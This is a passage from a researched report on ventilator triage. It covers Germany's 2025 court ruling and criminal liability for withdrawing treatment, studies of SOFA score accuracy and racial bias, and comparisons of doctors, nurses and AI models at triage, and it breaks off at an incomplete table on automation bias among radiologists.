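Many doctors welcomed the result as a win for medical judgment, although the court did not hold that triage must be free of rules. The medical association in Bremen, the state where two of the complainants work, responded with a press release titled *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose treatment ranks highly"; Ärztekammer Bremen, 2025). The court found that the federation lacked the power to pass section 5c, so it did not decide whether the section's content was acceptable. A state parliament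 could pass a very similar law, and the court would then have to decide whether that law restricted doctors too much.

The 2021 ruling still stands, so some legislature must protect disabled patients by law. One critic on Verfassungsblog complained that the court had faulted the legislature for doing nothing, then told it four years later that it was not the legislature responsible.

### Can a doctor go to prison for taking a ventilator away?

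The annulment removed the explicit ban on ex post triage, but the criminal code still applies. Schuster writes that a doctor who abruptly ends one patient's intensive treatment in order to treat another may be guilty of intentional homicide if the first patient dies. Refusing treatment at the outset can also be a crime, but German law offers a defence. If two patients arrive together and there is one ventilator, the doctor has a duty to treat both but can treat only one. German courts have recognised such a "collision of duties" since 1890.

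Lawyers usually discuss the harder case through a thought experiment from 1951. A railway switchman sees a goods train heading for a crowded passenger train, and diverts it onto a siding, where it kills a few track workers. Most people would sympathise with him, yet under German law he acts illegally. Schuster gives three reasons:

- Every life has the highest value, so nobody can add lives up or make one person die for others.
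- Killing someone is worse than failing to rescue someone.
- A person who is already safe has a stronger claim than a person who only hopes for rescue.

All three seem to protect Carmen, who is on the ventilator, against Dev, who is waiting for it. If a court treats disconnecting Carmen as killing her, the doctor is in the switchman's position. If the court treats it as stopping treatment, the doctor can argue that she had duties to two patients and could fulfil only one. Schuster regards triage as mainly a conflict between duties to act, which makes the second description more plausible.

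A doctor whom the court compared to the switchman would have few defences left. The code excuses people who break the law to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, but Dev is a stranger to the doctor. Many scholars would also excuse someone who sacrifices a few people to save many, although no statute provides for this. Courts considered the idea after the Second World War, when psychiatrists who had handed patients over to the Nazi killing programme claimed they had done so to save others. In many cases the judges found the claim was a lie, and the Federal Supreme Court has accepted no such defence since 1949. Sacrificing Carmen to save Dev would not fit this defence well anyway, because it would save only one person.

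American law may be more lenient. Schuster notes that its lesser-evil defence does not seem to rule out weighing lives against each other. The same act could therefore follow official advice in New York and possibly be homicide in Berlin. After the 2025 order, the law firm Heuking warned of consequences for doctors' criminal liability in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). Doctors can no longer rely on Section 5c, which had set out what they could lawfully do when choosing between new patients.

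### What 26 German doctors think

German doctors seem willing to withdraw treatment in cases where the law does not allow it. All 26 physicians whom Seelig and colleagues interviewed for their October 2026 study supported ex post triage in an absolute emergency. The interviews took place before the 2025 order, when section 5c still banned it. Military and civilian doctors did not differ in their ethical reasoning. Both groups put saving as many patients as possible ahead of any one patient's wishes, and both thought the final decision belongs to doctors.

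They disliked describing the decision as a choice between two people. They said doctors should assess each patient individually and ask whether treatment still offers a realistic prospect of surviving the illness. This does not quite fit the situation, because doctors can end Carmen's treatment if it is hopeless, whether or not Dev is waiting, but if it is not hopeless, they would be ending it because he is waiting. One military physician acknowledged this openly, arguing that in an exceptional situation doctors could justify harming an individual by stopping treatment for lack of resources.

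Few of these doctors wanted full discretion. A civilian physician told the interviewers that withdrawing treatment would need a well-structured, written process and perhaps several specialists, because deciding that someone no longer has a chance is harder than it sounds. The physicians called lotteries and first come, first served unprofessional, and said that triage should rest on objective medical criteria. They would object more to what section 5c prohibited than to having a rule.

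The study has limits. The researchers recruited doctors through the offices of chief physicians, and those with a particular interest in triage were probably more likely to take part. No German hospital withdrew treatment for triage during the pandemic, so the doctors were describing what they thought they would do.

### What the German states have done since

Two days after the court published its order, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree quickly on uniform rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, they argued that a person's survival must not depend on where he lives (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, 2025).

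The states have moved slowly. In December 2025 a member of Berlin's parliament asked the city government what interim rules applied and when it would propose a law. The government's reply named no interim rules and gave no timetable (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). The government said that all 16 states should have the same rules and were discussing how to achieve this. In January 2026 the Christian Democrats in Bremen's parliament called for a bill, and for an interim rule until the states agreed (Bremische Bürgerschaft, *Menschenwürde garantieren*, 2026).

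Nine months after the court's order, the states were still working on a common approach to triage rules. It was on the agenda when their health ministers met in Hanover in June 2026, with an amendment from Bremen (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). In states without their own law, doctors have only non-binding professional recommendations, as they did in 2021.

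In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat asked the states to keep the ban on ex post triage and add trained patient advocates, who would look out for prejudice in each decision. Doctors would have to record the facts and assumptions behind their estimates, and at least some of the people deciding would have to be nurses or doctors not treating the patients. Medical staff would still make the final decision, but the council argues that preventing discrimination is not a medical skill, so parliaments should not leave doctors to set the limits.

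The council also wants to prohibit doctors from comparing patients' chances of survival when several have a real chance, which section 5c allowed. It says such comparisons invite discrimination. Ben's 65% and Carmen's 60% would count as equal, and so presumably would Dev's 70%. The council does not say who should then get the ventilator. The obvious options are a lottery and order of arrival, but the doctors whom Seelig and colleagues interviewed rejected both.

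## How accurate were the scores, and whom did their errors harm?

The German doctors who called lotteries unprofessional wanted objective medical criteria, which in most written protocols means a score. The case for a score depends on how well it predicts who will die. Since 2020 researchers have tested this on the records of more than 200,000 patients. Hardly any of these patients went through triage, because hospitals almost never used the protocols.

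### How often did hospitals refuse treatment under a protocol?

New York City was the centre of the American epidemic in spring 2020, but *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* (Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) reports only one documented case of a hospital there rationing a ventilator under the state's guidelines. Idaho and Alaska, whose SOFA rules were identical or similar to New York's, activated crisis standards in autumn 2021. Activation allowed hospitals to ration ventilators, but it does not show that any did.

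Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, describe six Boston-area hospitals that scored their intensive care patients in April and May 2020 in case they ran short of beds or ventilators. The hospitals found enough of both, so no hospital used the scores to decide treatment. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 22 hospitals around Chicago and St. Louis over two years of the pandemic. None of them activated crisis standards or ran out of ventilators.

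Nobody counted the choices doctors made without a protocol. An emergency doctor with "sole discretion" over ventilators, as at NYU Langone, could have withheld one because few were left, and the records might show only a medical reason.

Most evidence about the scores therefore comes from simulations. Researchers use the records of patients who all received treatment to calculate their scores and work out whom a protocol would have refused. One advantage over studying real triage is that the researchers know which of these patients survived with a ventilator. After real triage, nobody can be sure whether a patient who died without a ventilator would have lived with one.

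Simulations also have weaknesses. Researchers usually assume that every patient without a ventilator dies, and they often count missing test results as normal, which makes some patients look healthier than they were. Simulations also leave out triage officers' arithmetic errors, families' appeals, and doctors who exaggerate a patient's chances. But a real trial would assign dying patients to different rationing rules, which Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rule out as unethical in *Simulating crisis triage*.

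### How well did the scores rank patients?

SOFA ranks intensive care patients in general fairly well. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compares ethnic groups in two large American databases. In nearly every group, SOFA had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.79.

*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) studied 113,158 patients admitted to 27 hospitals with acute respiratory failure or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SOFA's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.76 for LAPS2, the score that Pittsburgh recommends.

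SOFA did much worse with COVID-19 patients who were about to need a ventilator. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites an AUROC of only 0.59 for them. A likely reason is that these patients resemble each other, since nearly all patients waiting in a surge have the same disease and failing lungs. An ordinary intensive care unit holds both people recovering overnight from surgery and people with four failing organs, and almost any score can tell them apart.

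Hermsen and colleagues tested SOFA on 7,660 patients, about 90% of them with COVID-19, who needed a ventilator, a lot of extra oxygen or drugs to maintain their blood pressure. In the hospitals around St. Louis, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54. New York's three score bands had 0.51, barely better than chance. Poor records may explain part of this, since the researchers warn that SOFA scores from hospital databases depend on how staff document patients.

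They then used data from the Chicago area to build a formula that adds age to SOFA, and tested it around St. Louis. The formula is 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA, so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. It raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62, which is still weak. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the formula puts them in the wrong order about 38 times in 100.

The formula reverses New York's ranking of the four patients who needed the two ventilators. Alice, who is 34, had 9 SOFA points, too many to enter the lottery. With age included, she scores 0.26 × 16 + 9, or about 13 points, the best of the four. Dev scores 14 and Carmen 15. Ben, who is 71 and had the best SOFA score, comes last with 19.

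Leaving age out of a score mostly harms younger patients. In the St. Louis area, SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died. A hospital that relied on SOFA would have given the two groups almost the same priority, although the older patients were six times as likely to die.

### How can a score rank patients well and still be unfair?

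A score can rank patients well within every group and still overstate the risk for one group. Suppose that a score sorts 300 patients from Group A and 300 from Group B into three bands, with 100 patients from each group in each band. These numbers are invented:

| Band | Deaths predicted per 100 | Deaths in Group A | Deaths in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle risk | 40 | 40 | 20 |
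| High risk | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| **AUROC** | | **0.82** | **0.80** |

In both groups, the death rate rises with each higher band, so the AUROC is almost the same. Someone who checked only the AUROC would approve the score, even though it is badly calibrated for Group B, whose patients die less often than predicted in every band.

Now suppose the hospital has 100 ventilators for the 200 patients in the middle band, and nobody survives without one. The score ranks all 200 equally, so the hospital holds a lottery. About 50 patients from each group win, and 30 + 40 = 70 people live. If the hospital knew the true risks, it would give all 100 ventilators to Group B, and 80 people would live. Because of the miscalibration, ten fewer people live, and about 50 people in Group B go without a ventilator they should have received under the protocol's own aim.

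Ashana and colleagues found a similar pattern by race. SOFA and LAPS2 both predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients, although LAPS2 was better calibrated overall.

They also simulated the effect on priority, but summaries of the result differ. Their abstract states that 81.6% of Black patients "were included in lower-priority CSC categories", and that 9.4% of all Black patients were wrongly kept out of the top category. Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a blog post by one of the researchers, instead states that 81% of the Black patients in the lower-priority categories should have been in the top one. On that reading, the two percentages are consistent, since about 115 of every 1,000 Black patients would have fallen below the top category and 94 of them belonged in it.

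*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Under New York's bands, 4.0% of the Black patients in the top group died, compared with 5.1% of the white patients. To measure the error, the researchers raised the cut-offs for Black patients until Black and white patients who qualified for treatment had similar odds of dying, which took an increase of 2 points.

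The adjustment moved between 2.3% and 15.6% of Black patients' stays into a group that would get treatment, depending on the protocol and the severity of the shortage. Even the 2.3% represents 379 of the 669 stays in which Black patients had the lowest priority. If a hospital had refused only that group, the error would have caused more than half of its refusals of Black patients.

The error varied. In New York's middle group, 22.2% of Black patients and 21.1% of white patients died, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data also predate COVID-19, and Miller and colleagues mention early reports that Black and white patients hospitalized with COVID-19 survived at equal rates.

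Part of the explanation is that SOFA bases its kidney points on creatinine, a waste product from muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Black patients have higher creatinine levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. They are also more likely to have chronic kidney disease, which SOFA scores in the same way as recent kidney failure.

Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying than white patients with the same kidney points. Black patients had higher odds of dying than white patients with the same clotting points, and there was no significant difference for the other four organ systems. When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from SOFA, the racial miscalibration shrank.

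Alice's creatinine level could have determined whether she got a ventilator. If it had been 2.4 for years, her 2 kidney points would reveal little about her chances of surviving pneumonia. Without them, she would have had 7 points and entered New York's lottery. But a score without creatinine would also miss recent kidney failure, which is a warning sign.

Age explains some of the gap too. In Miller and colleagues' data, Black patients were almost eight years younger on average than white patients, and SOFA overstates the risk for younger people. The gap shrank but did not disappear when they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Hermsen and colleagues got a similar result around St. Louis, where 12.0% of Black patients' periods on life support ended in death. SOFA had predicted 13.6%, and the formula with age predicted 13.4%.

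Some studies found no racial disparity. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* reports no significant association between priority scores and race or ethnicity among 1,127 patients in two hospitals. This is reassuring about who would have been first in the queue, but the scores could still have been inaccurate. In the data Miller and colleagues analysed, Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, 4, but Black patients died less often than white patients with equal scores.

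*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of five hospitals in Connecticut, found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also reports higher scores for Black patients with COVID-19, but no significant difference in deaths in hospital. This would be expected if SOFA overstated Black patients' risk, though the study could have missed a small difference in deaths.

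### Can an accurate score still disadvantage Black patients?

The Boston hospitals used a Massachusetts state protocol similar to Pittsburgh's. It gave 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score and up to 4 more for serious long-term illness, and patients with 6 to 8 points had the lowest priority. Nurses reassigned from other duties collected the data during the surge, and nobody checked its quality. This is a weakness, but a hospital would collect scores in roughly the same way in a real crisis.

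Riviello and colleagues analysed 498 adults. Twelve of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest-priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). The difference is barely statistically significant, and it would not be if a few patients had scored differently.

The researchers then simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. They counted a patient as an excess death if the patient had actually survived but would not have had a ventilator under the protocol. If only the top priority group had got ventilators, 18 of the 41 Black patients (43.9%) would have been excess deaths, compared with 58 of the 203 other patients (28.6%). In a milder shortage, where only the lowest priority group went without, two Black patients (4.9%) and six others (3.0%) would have been excess deaths.

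Unlike Ashana and Miller, Riviello and colleagues detected no miscalibration. The AUROC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients, and predicted deaths matched actual deaths reasonably well in both groups. The study included only 79 Black patients, so it could have missed a moderate error. But the researchers offer another explanation, that Black patients arrived sicker; 72% of Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of white patients.

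If that explanation is right, a better score would not remove the inequality. One participant in New York's workgroup had feared this. Even a perfectly calibrated score would put more Black patients last, because more of them would be likely to die.

In the severe shortage, a lottery caused 88 excess deaths and the score caused 76, a difference that could be due to chance. In the milder shortage, the lottery caused 23 and the score caused 8. Neither method was consistently better for any one racial group.

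Hayley Gershengorn, the intensive care doctor who led the two-hospital study that found no disparity, wrote a commentary on the Boston results. CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority* reports that she argued against abandoning such protocols, because the likely alternatives are a lottery, treating patients in order of arrival, or rationing that favours people with money and connections. She wanted patients and caregivers on the committees that write the rules.

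### How many patients would New York's time limits have killed?

The most lethal errors in these simulations came from New York's rule that patients must improve on schedule to keep a ventilator. Walsh and colleagues applied it in their 2022 study to 884 patients with COVID-19 whom one New York hospital system had put on ventilators in spring 2020. They treated every patient whom the rule rated blue as losing the ventilator or never getting one, and then checked who had really survived:

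| Assessment | Patients assessed | Rated blue | Blue patients who really survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ventilator | 884 | 121 | 31 (26%) |
| Day 2 | 678 | 404 | 136 (34%) |
| Day 5 | 226 | 162 | 75 (46%) |
| Day 7 | 56 | 49 | 34 (69%) |

Over 11 days the rule rated 742 patients blue, 280 of whom actually survived. It became less accurate the longer a patient had been on the ventilator. By day 7, most of the patients it would have disconnected went on to leave hospital alive. This supports Han and Koch's objection that the time limits do not suit COVID-19. When the researchers moved the first reassessment from day 2 to day 5, the number of patients who survived under the rule rose from 65 to 97.

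These numbers exaggerate the harm, because the simulation disconnected blue patients even when nobody else needed a ventilator. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, 2023) therefore limited the supply to 250 ventilators, a number the hospital system had actually exceeded for about 15 days. They ran the simulation 10,000 times because the guidelines use lotteries.

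In the simulation, an average of 164 patients were refused a ventilator or lost one, and 44.4% of them had survived in reality. Of the new patients who got the reallocated ventilators, 34.8% survived. Reallocating about 154 ventilators would have led to about 71 deaths and saved about 53 lives. The difference in survival rates falls just short of statistical significance, so the rule may have done no harm overall. But the rule was meant to save more lives, and the simulation showed no sign that it would have. It also showed no sign that the rule worsened racial disparities.

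More careful triage officers would not have prevented these deaths, because the officers would have been applying the rule correctly. Software applying the same rule would have disconnected the same patients.

The 2023 study also tested a fix, which divided the blue category by current SOFA score and took ventilators from the sickest patients first. Under this rule, only 25.3% of the patients who would have gone without a ventilator had actually survived. The researchers tested the fix on the same patients whose data had revealed the problem, so it might work less well elsewhere.

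*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (2024) is somewhat more favorable to New York's rules. It simulates five protocols on 3,707 admissions to a New York hospital system, with one bed for every two patients. In the simulation, New York's rules saved about 13 lives per thousand patients, a protocol from Maryland saved about 8, and ranking patients by age band saved about 29.

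### Would ex post triage have helped disabled patients in Germany?

Section 5c banned ex post triage to protect disabled people, among others. Garber, Brunner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post* that the ban would have harmed the people it was meant to protect. They simulated a 60-bed intensive care unit where 70% of patients had a disability or an earlier illness. Ten new patients waited for a bed in each of three rounds. They drew every patient's risk of death from ranges based on published studies of COVID-19.

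In the version closest to the law, most beds were already full, doctors gave the last tenth to the patients most likely to survive, and beds later passed to new patients at random. In the alternative, doctors practised ex post triage, which means they could stop treating one patient to treat another with a better chance of survival. After the first round, this reduced the death rate among patients in the unit from 34.1% to 27.9%. The rate fell from 42.9% to 35.3% among patients with a disability or earlier illness and hardly changed among the others.

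The overall result supports ex post triage, which saves nearly four more people with the same 60 beds. But the study's conclusion about disabled people does not follow, because its percentages count only patients who are in a bed.

Suppose ten disabled patients are in the unit, four with an 80% risk of death and six with a 30% risk. On average, five of them die. If doctors give the four high-risk patients' beds to patients without disabilities, the death rate among the disabled patients still in the unit falls from 50% to 30%. But the four who lost their beds die, so average deaths among the ten rise from 5 to 5.8. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that ex post triage leaves more disabled and previously ill patients untreated, but they leave those patients out of their death rates.

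The doctors in the German simulation also knew every patient's risk. The researchers tested the effect of errors only by raising or lowering all the risks by 10%, which leaves the patients in the same order. SOFA's errors with younger patients and Black patients change the order. The German simulation therefore estimates how many lives ex post triage could save with accurate predictions, while the 2023 New York simulation estimates the effect of ex post triage with SOFA.

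### What did the audits change?

Ashana's results appeared online in March 2021. The University of Pittsburgh framework dated 9 April 2021 recommends LAPS2 instead of SOFA. This should reduce the errors but not eliminate them, since LAPS2 also overstated risk for Black patients. Pittsburgh's deduction for people from deprived neighbourhoods compensates for disadvantage that remains even when a score is accurate, as the score may have been in Boston.

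Miller and colleagues describe another way to compensate, by reserving some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and applying the protocol separately within each group. Adjusting scores by race would be more direct, but Hermsen and colleagues reject it for legal, political and practical reasons. They want researchers to remove the bias from the prediction itself.

After the Office for Civil Rights issued its 2020 guidance, which covered age as well as disability, many states removed age from their triage protocols or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 allows a programme to use age as a stand-in for something it cannot measure directly, such as the chance of surviving. No court has ruled on whether this allowance covers triage.

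Most protocols still rely on SOFA. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (2024) cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used it, and in May 2026 Walsh and colleagues still described its use as almost universal. One reason is that it is simple. Hermsen and colleagues say more complex models might predict better, but they doubt that public health agencies will adopt models that people find hard to understand.

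Protocols also disagree with each other. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two of them to the same patients. One gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of admissions and the other to 8.9%, and the two groups were mostly different patients. Gershengorn called for a single national document, arguing that nobody can trust a decision that would have been different at "a hospital down the street".

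Walsh and colleagues have built a simulation to find out which of eight approaches to triage saves the most lives. The eight include New York's protocol, a lottery, and first come, first served. The simulation uses the records of 2,365 patients from New York's first surge and can vary the assumption that everyone without a ventilator dies. Their May 2026 paper describes the method and leaves the results for a separate publication.

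## Do doctors judge better than a score or a machine?

Most evidence suggests that doctors predict death better than scores do, although New York's planners replaced the treating doctor's opinion with a score.

### Doctors against scores

*Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies in which intensive care doctors and a score or formula predicted which critically ill adults would die. Across seven of the studies, the combined AUROC was 0.85 for the doctors and 0.63 for the scores. The diagnostic odds ratio was 12.43 for the doctors and 2.25 for the scores, meaning that the odds of a death prediction were that many times as high for patients who died as for patients who survived. A method that recognises deaths and survivals equally well would sort about 78 patients in 100 correctly at the first ratio and 60 at the second.

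Doctors can consider things SOFA ignores, such as whether a patient's high creatinine is new or has lasted for years. But doctors also affect the outcome they are predicting. If they expect a patient to die, they may stop treatment sooner and so make the prediction come true. Researchers who only observe ordinary care cannot tell how much of the doctors' greater accuracy comes from this.

Sinuff and colleagues rated even the doctors as only moderately accurate, and thought that predictions in the first 24 hours were of limited use for decisions about patients. Doctors can also be too pessimistic. French intensive care doctors overestimated patients' risk of death when deciding whether to admit them, both for those they admitted and for those they turned away. Such overestimates do little harm if a doctor is only ranking patients, but they matter a great deal when she must decide whether treatment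 is hopeless.

Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Clinical judgement superior to risk-stratification for identifying ICU admission* describes a Dutch review that also favoured clinicians, this time at identifying who should go to intensive care. The clinicians had an advantage, since doctors decide who is admitted and the clinicians were partly predicting their colleagues' decisions.

Better formulas narrow the gap between scores and doctors. *Machine learning for the prediction of sepsis-related death*, a 2023 analysis of 50 studies, reports a combined result of 0.774 for machine learning models at predicting death on the validation data, against 0.689 for standard scores, on a measure that works like the AUROC. The doctors' 0.85 came from different patients in different decades, so comparing it with 0.774 can't show whether doctors would still predict better.

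### Do people agree about the same patient?

A bedside doctor is also a poor model for a triage officer, who decides from a form about people she has never met. In Washington State, 11 triage teams made such decisions in simulations during the winter of 2020–21. Each team had at least two clinicians and someone trained in medical ethics. The teams saw a short summary of each patient, without sex or race, and typically spent 102 seconds on it. The summaries described real patients, and the organisers knew who had survived.

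The typical team was right 71% of the time about whether a patient would leave hospital alive. The teams' error rates imply that about 42% of the assessments were of patients who died, so a team that always predicted survival would have been right about 58% of the time. About a third of the patients the teams expected to die survived.

When the teams sorted the same patients into priority groups, their weighted kappa was 0.53. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The Dutch simulation in *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* had a similar result. Eight teams ranked the same fictitious patients in similar but not identical orders, and differed more often over their reasons. Many members did not know the guideline in detail and corrected each other's readings of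 it as they worked, and some teams departed from it.

Rules can make people more consistent. *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, published in 2016, reports that raters who used an algorithm to set priorities for intensive care agreed with each other more than doctors who relied on their own judgment. But rules do not guarantee agreement. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, published in June 2026, describes a test of an ambulance triage scale on 30 written cases. Between them, the raters placed nine of the cases in all four urgency levels, and they all chose the same level for only three.

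Overall agreement in that test was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call poor. Most of the disagreement arose while people were applying the rule. The triage scale also lets staff raise a patient's urgency on their own judgment, but agreement rose only to 0.62 when the researchers left out those changes. Software would remove this disagreement because it gives the same answer every time it receives the same measurements, though people might still disagree about the measurements.

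### How often do nurses sort emergency patients wrongly?

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I (most urgent) to level V. The triage nurse assigns a level based on vital signs and her own judgment of how ill the patient is and how many kinds of tests and treatments the patient will need.

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the triage levels assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with the care patients then needed. For example, they counted a level III patient as undertriaged if the patient soon needed a life-saving treatment, and as overtriaged if the patient needed fewer than two kinds of test or treatment.

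By these definitions, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated patients too urgent in 28.9% of visits and not urgent enough in 3.3%, or 176,131 visits. The index identified only 66% of critically ill patients. In nearly 12,000 of the undertriaged visits, the patient turned out to need concentrated glucose for low blood sugar, which a finger-prick test can detect in seconds. The rate of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals.

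The 32.2% figure overstates the nurses' mistakes, because they had to decide before they had the test results. A nurse who rates chest pain as urgent has done her job even if the cause proves to be indigestion.

Nurses also made both kinds of error more often with Black patients, undertriaging 4.0% of them compared with 3.1% of white patients, and overtriaging 34.6% compared with 26.0%. These figures do not adjust for other differences between the groups, but they show that SOFA's uneven errors are no reason to assume people would judge more fairly.

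### How good are machines at triage?

Computers now match or beat clinicians at several parts of emergency triage, but most of the evidence is about predictions and very little is about whether patients do better.

In a two-month study at seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system, more than 500 nurses and a machine learning model predicted which of nearly 50,000 patients would need admission, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model had trained on over a million earlier visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to a summary of the 2025 paper on the study by the medical reference service Epocrates.

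Those percentages make both the nurses and the model look better than they were. Doctors admitted only about a fifth of the patients, so anyone who always predicted that the patient would go home would have been right about 80% of the time. A more informative measure is the share of patients admitted by doctors whom each had correctly identified, which was 65% for the nurses and 71% for the model. On this task, adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not make it more accurate.

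Language models have had mixed results at triage. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven of them the triage notes of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, where doctors do the triage, and measured how closely the models' urgency ratings matched the doctors'. DeepSeek came closest, with a weighted kappa of 0.467. Gemini 2.5 was almost as close, and the fast version of GPT-5 was last with 0.176. The models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors did.

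The models made different errors about admission. Fast GPT-5 identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom doctors admitted. Qwen identified about 79%, but it would also have admitted about 43% of those whom doctors sent home.

Nedos and colleagues did not follow the patients up, so nobody knows whether the model or the doctor was right when they disagreed. A model that copied the Californian nurses perfectly would also have copied their mistakes. The 0.467 also looks better next to the 0.53 that Washington's teams reached among themselves, although the patients and the scales were different. Developers have since replaced all seven models with stronger ones, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

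Researchers in Boston gave written records of 76 real emergency patients to two doctors and to a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and compared their diagnoses, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study*. With only the information available at triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for about 67% of patients. The doctors did so for 55% and 50%, according to Hoodline's *Boston’s New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026), and the gap shrank as more information was added to the records. The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine of the 76 patients.

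The Boston doctors were at a disadvantage compared with emergency room doctors because they could not see or question the patients. New York's triage officer would have the same disadvantage. Even a correct diagnosis does not settle who should be treated first. The researchers call for prospective trials in their abstract, which MedicalBrief reprints.

Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, combined four studies of how well AI predicted which adults would deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUROC was 0.874. In the four studies that compared AI with conventional triage, AI's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Using a model, they estimated that AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. They warn that ranking patients well by risk does not show that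 patients fare better.

One large trial did measure patient outcomes. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, divided 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital equally between three triage systems. Nurses sorted one group with the Emergency Severity Index, one with the Manchester flowcharts and one with Infermedica, a program that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency level. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester flowcharts.

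This result is hard to believe. The study excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment, so deaths should have been rare. Yet an estimate as precise as Boğa's requires hundreds of deaths among the 12,000 patients in the comparison. The paper's definition of "recovered" also includes patients who died in the department, presumably by mistake. Boğa concedes that data from one hospital over about three weeks cannot firmly establish that the software caused the difference.

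Machines and people may also do better together. *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0* (Bartenschlager, Grieger and colleagues, 2023) used data from several thousand COVID-19 patients to test a decision tree that German emergency doctors recommend for choosing between home, an ordinary ward and intensive care. AI models outperformed the decision tree, and so did a method that combined human and machine decisions. The combined method performed about as well as AI alone overall and was significantly better at recognising patients who needed intensive care.

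They also tried adding a fourth destination, palliative care, for patients the software predicted would die, but this did not improve the results. A hospital using this version would have let software assign something close to the black tag.

### What is DARPA trying to automate?

In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called In the Moment. It concerns triage decisions on which experienced people disagree, so there are no correct answers on which to train or test software. DARPA asked researchers to choose trusted human decision-makers, measure the traits that shape their choices, and build algorithms that choose as they would. An alignment score measures how closely an algorithm matches these people, and DARPA wanted it to predict whether people would be willing to hand decisions to the algorithm. The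 programme was to begin with small units treating casualties far from a hospital and then move on to mass casualties.

Two army surgeons might treat the same casualties in different orders because one takes bigger risks to save the worst wounded. An algorithm could match either surgeon, and a high alignment score would not show that the surgeon was right. Whoever chooses which surgeon the algorithm should match also decides which kind of casualty comes first, much as New York's planners did when they picked the SOFA score.

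In DARPA's Triage Challenge, teams compete on questions that have correct answers. Some send drones and ground robots over a mock disaster site to find casualties and detect signs such as heavy bleeding or difficulty breathing without touching anyone. Others write software that searches patients' vital-sign data for early signs that they will need life-saving treatment. Actors and mannequins play the casualties at the disaster site, so the judges know the injuries and can mark each report. DARPA planned yearly rounds from 2024 to 2026.

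Good sensors would help a medic who cannot reach everyone, but finding the injuries does not decide whom to treat first.

### What happens when a person only approves?

Many proposals for AI triage have a clinician approve the machine's advice. The risk is that the clinician accepts it without properly checking it, a tendency called automation bias.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne measured it among 27 radiologists and published the results in 2023. The radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk with the help of what they believed was an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers had made the system suggest the wrong category for 12. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

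| Experience | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
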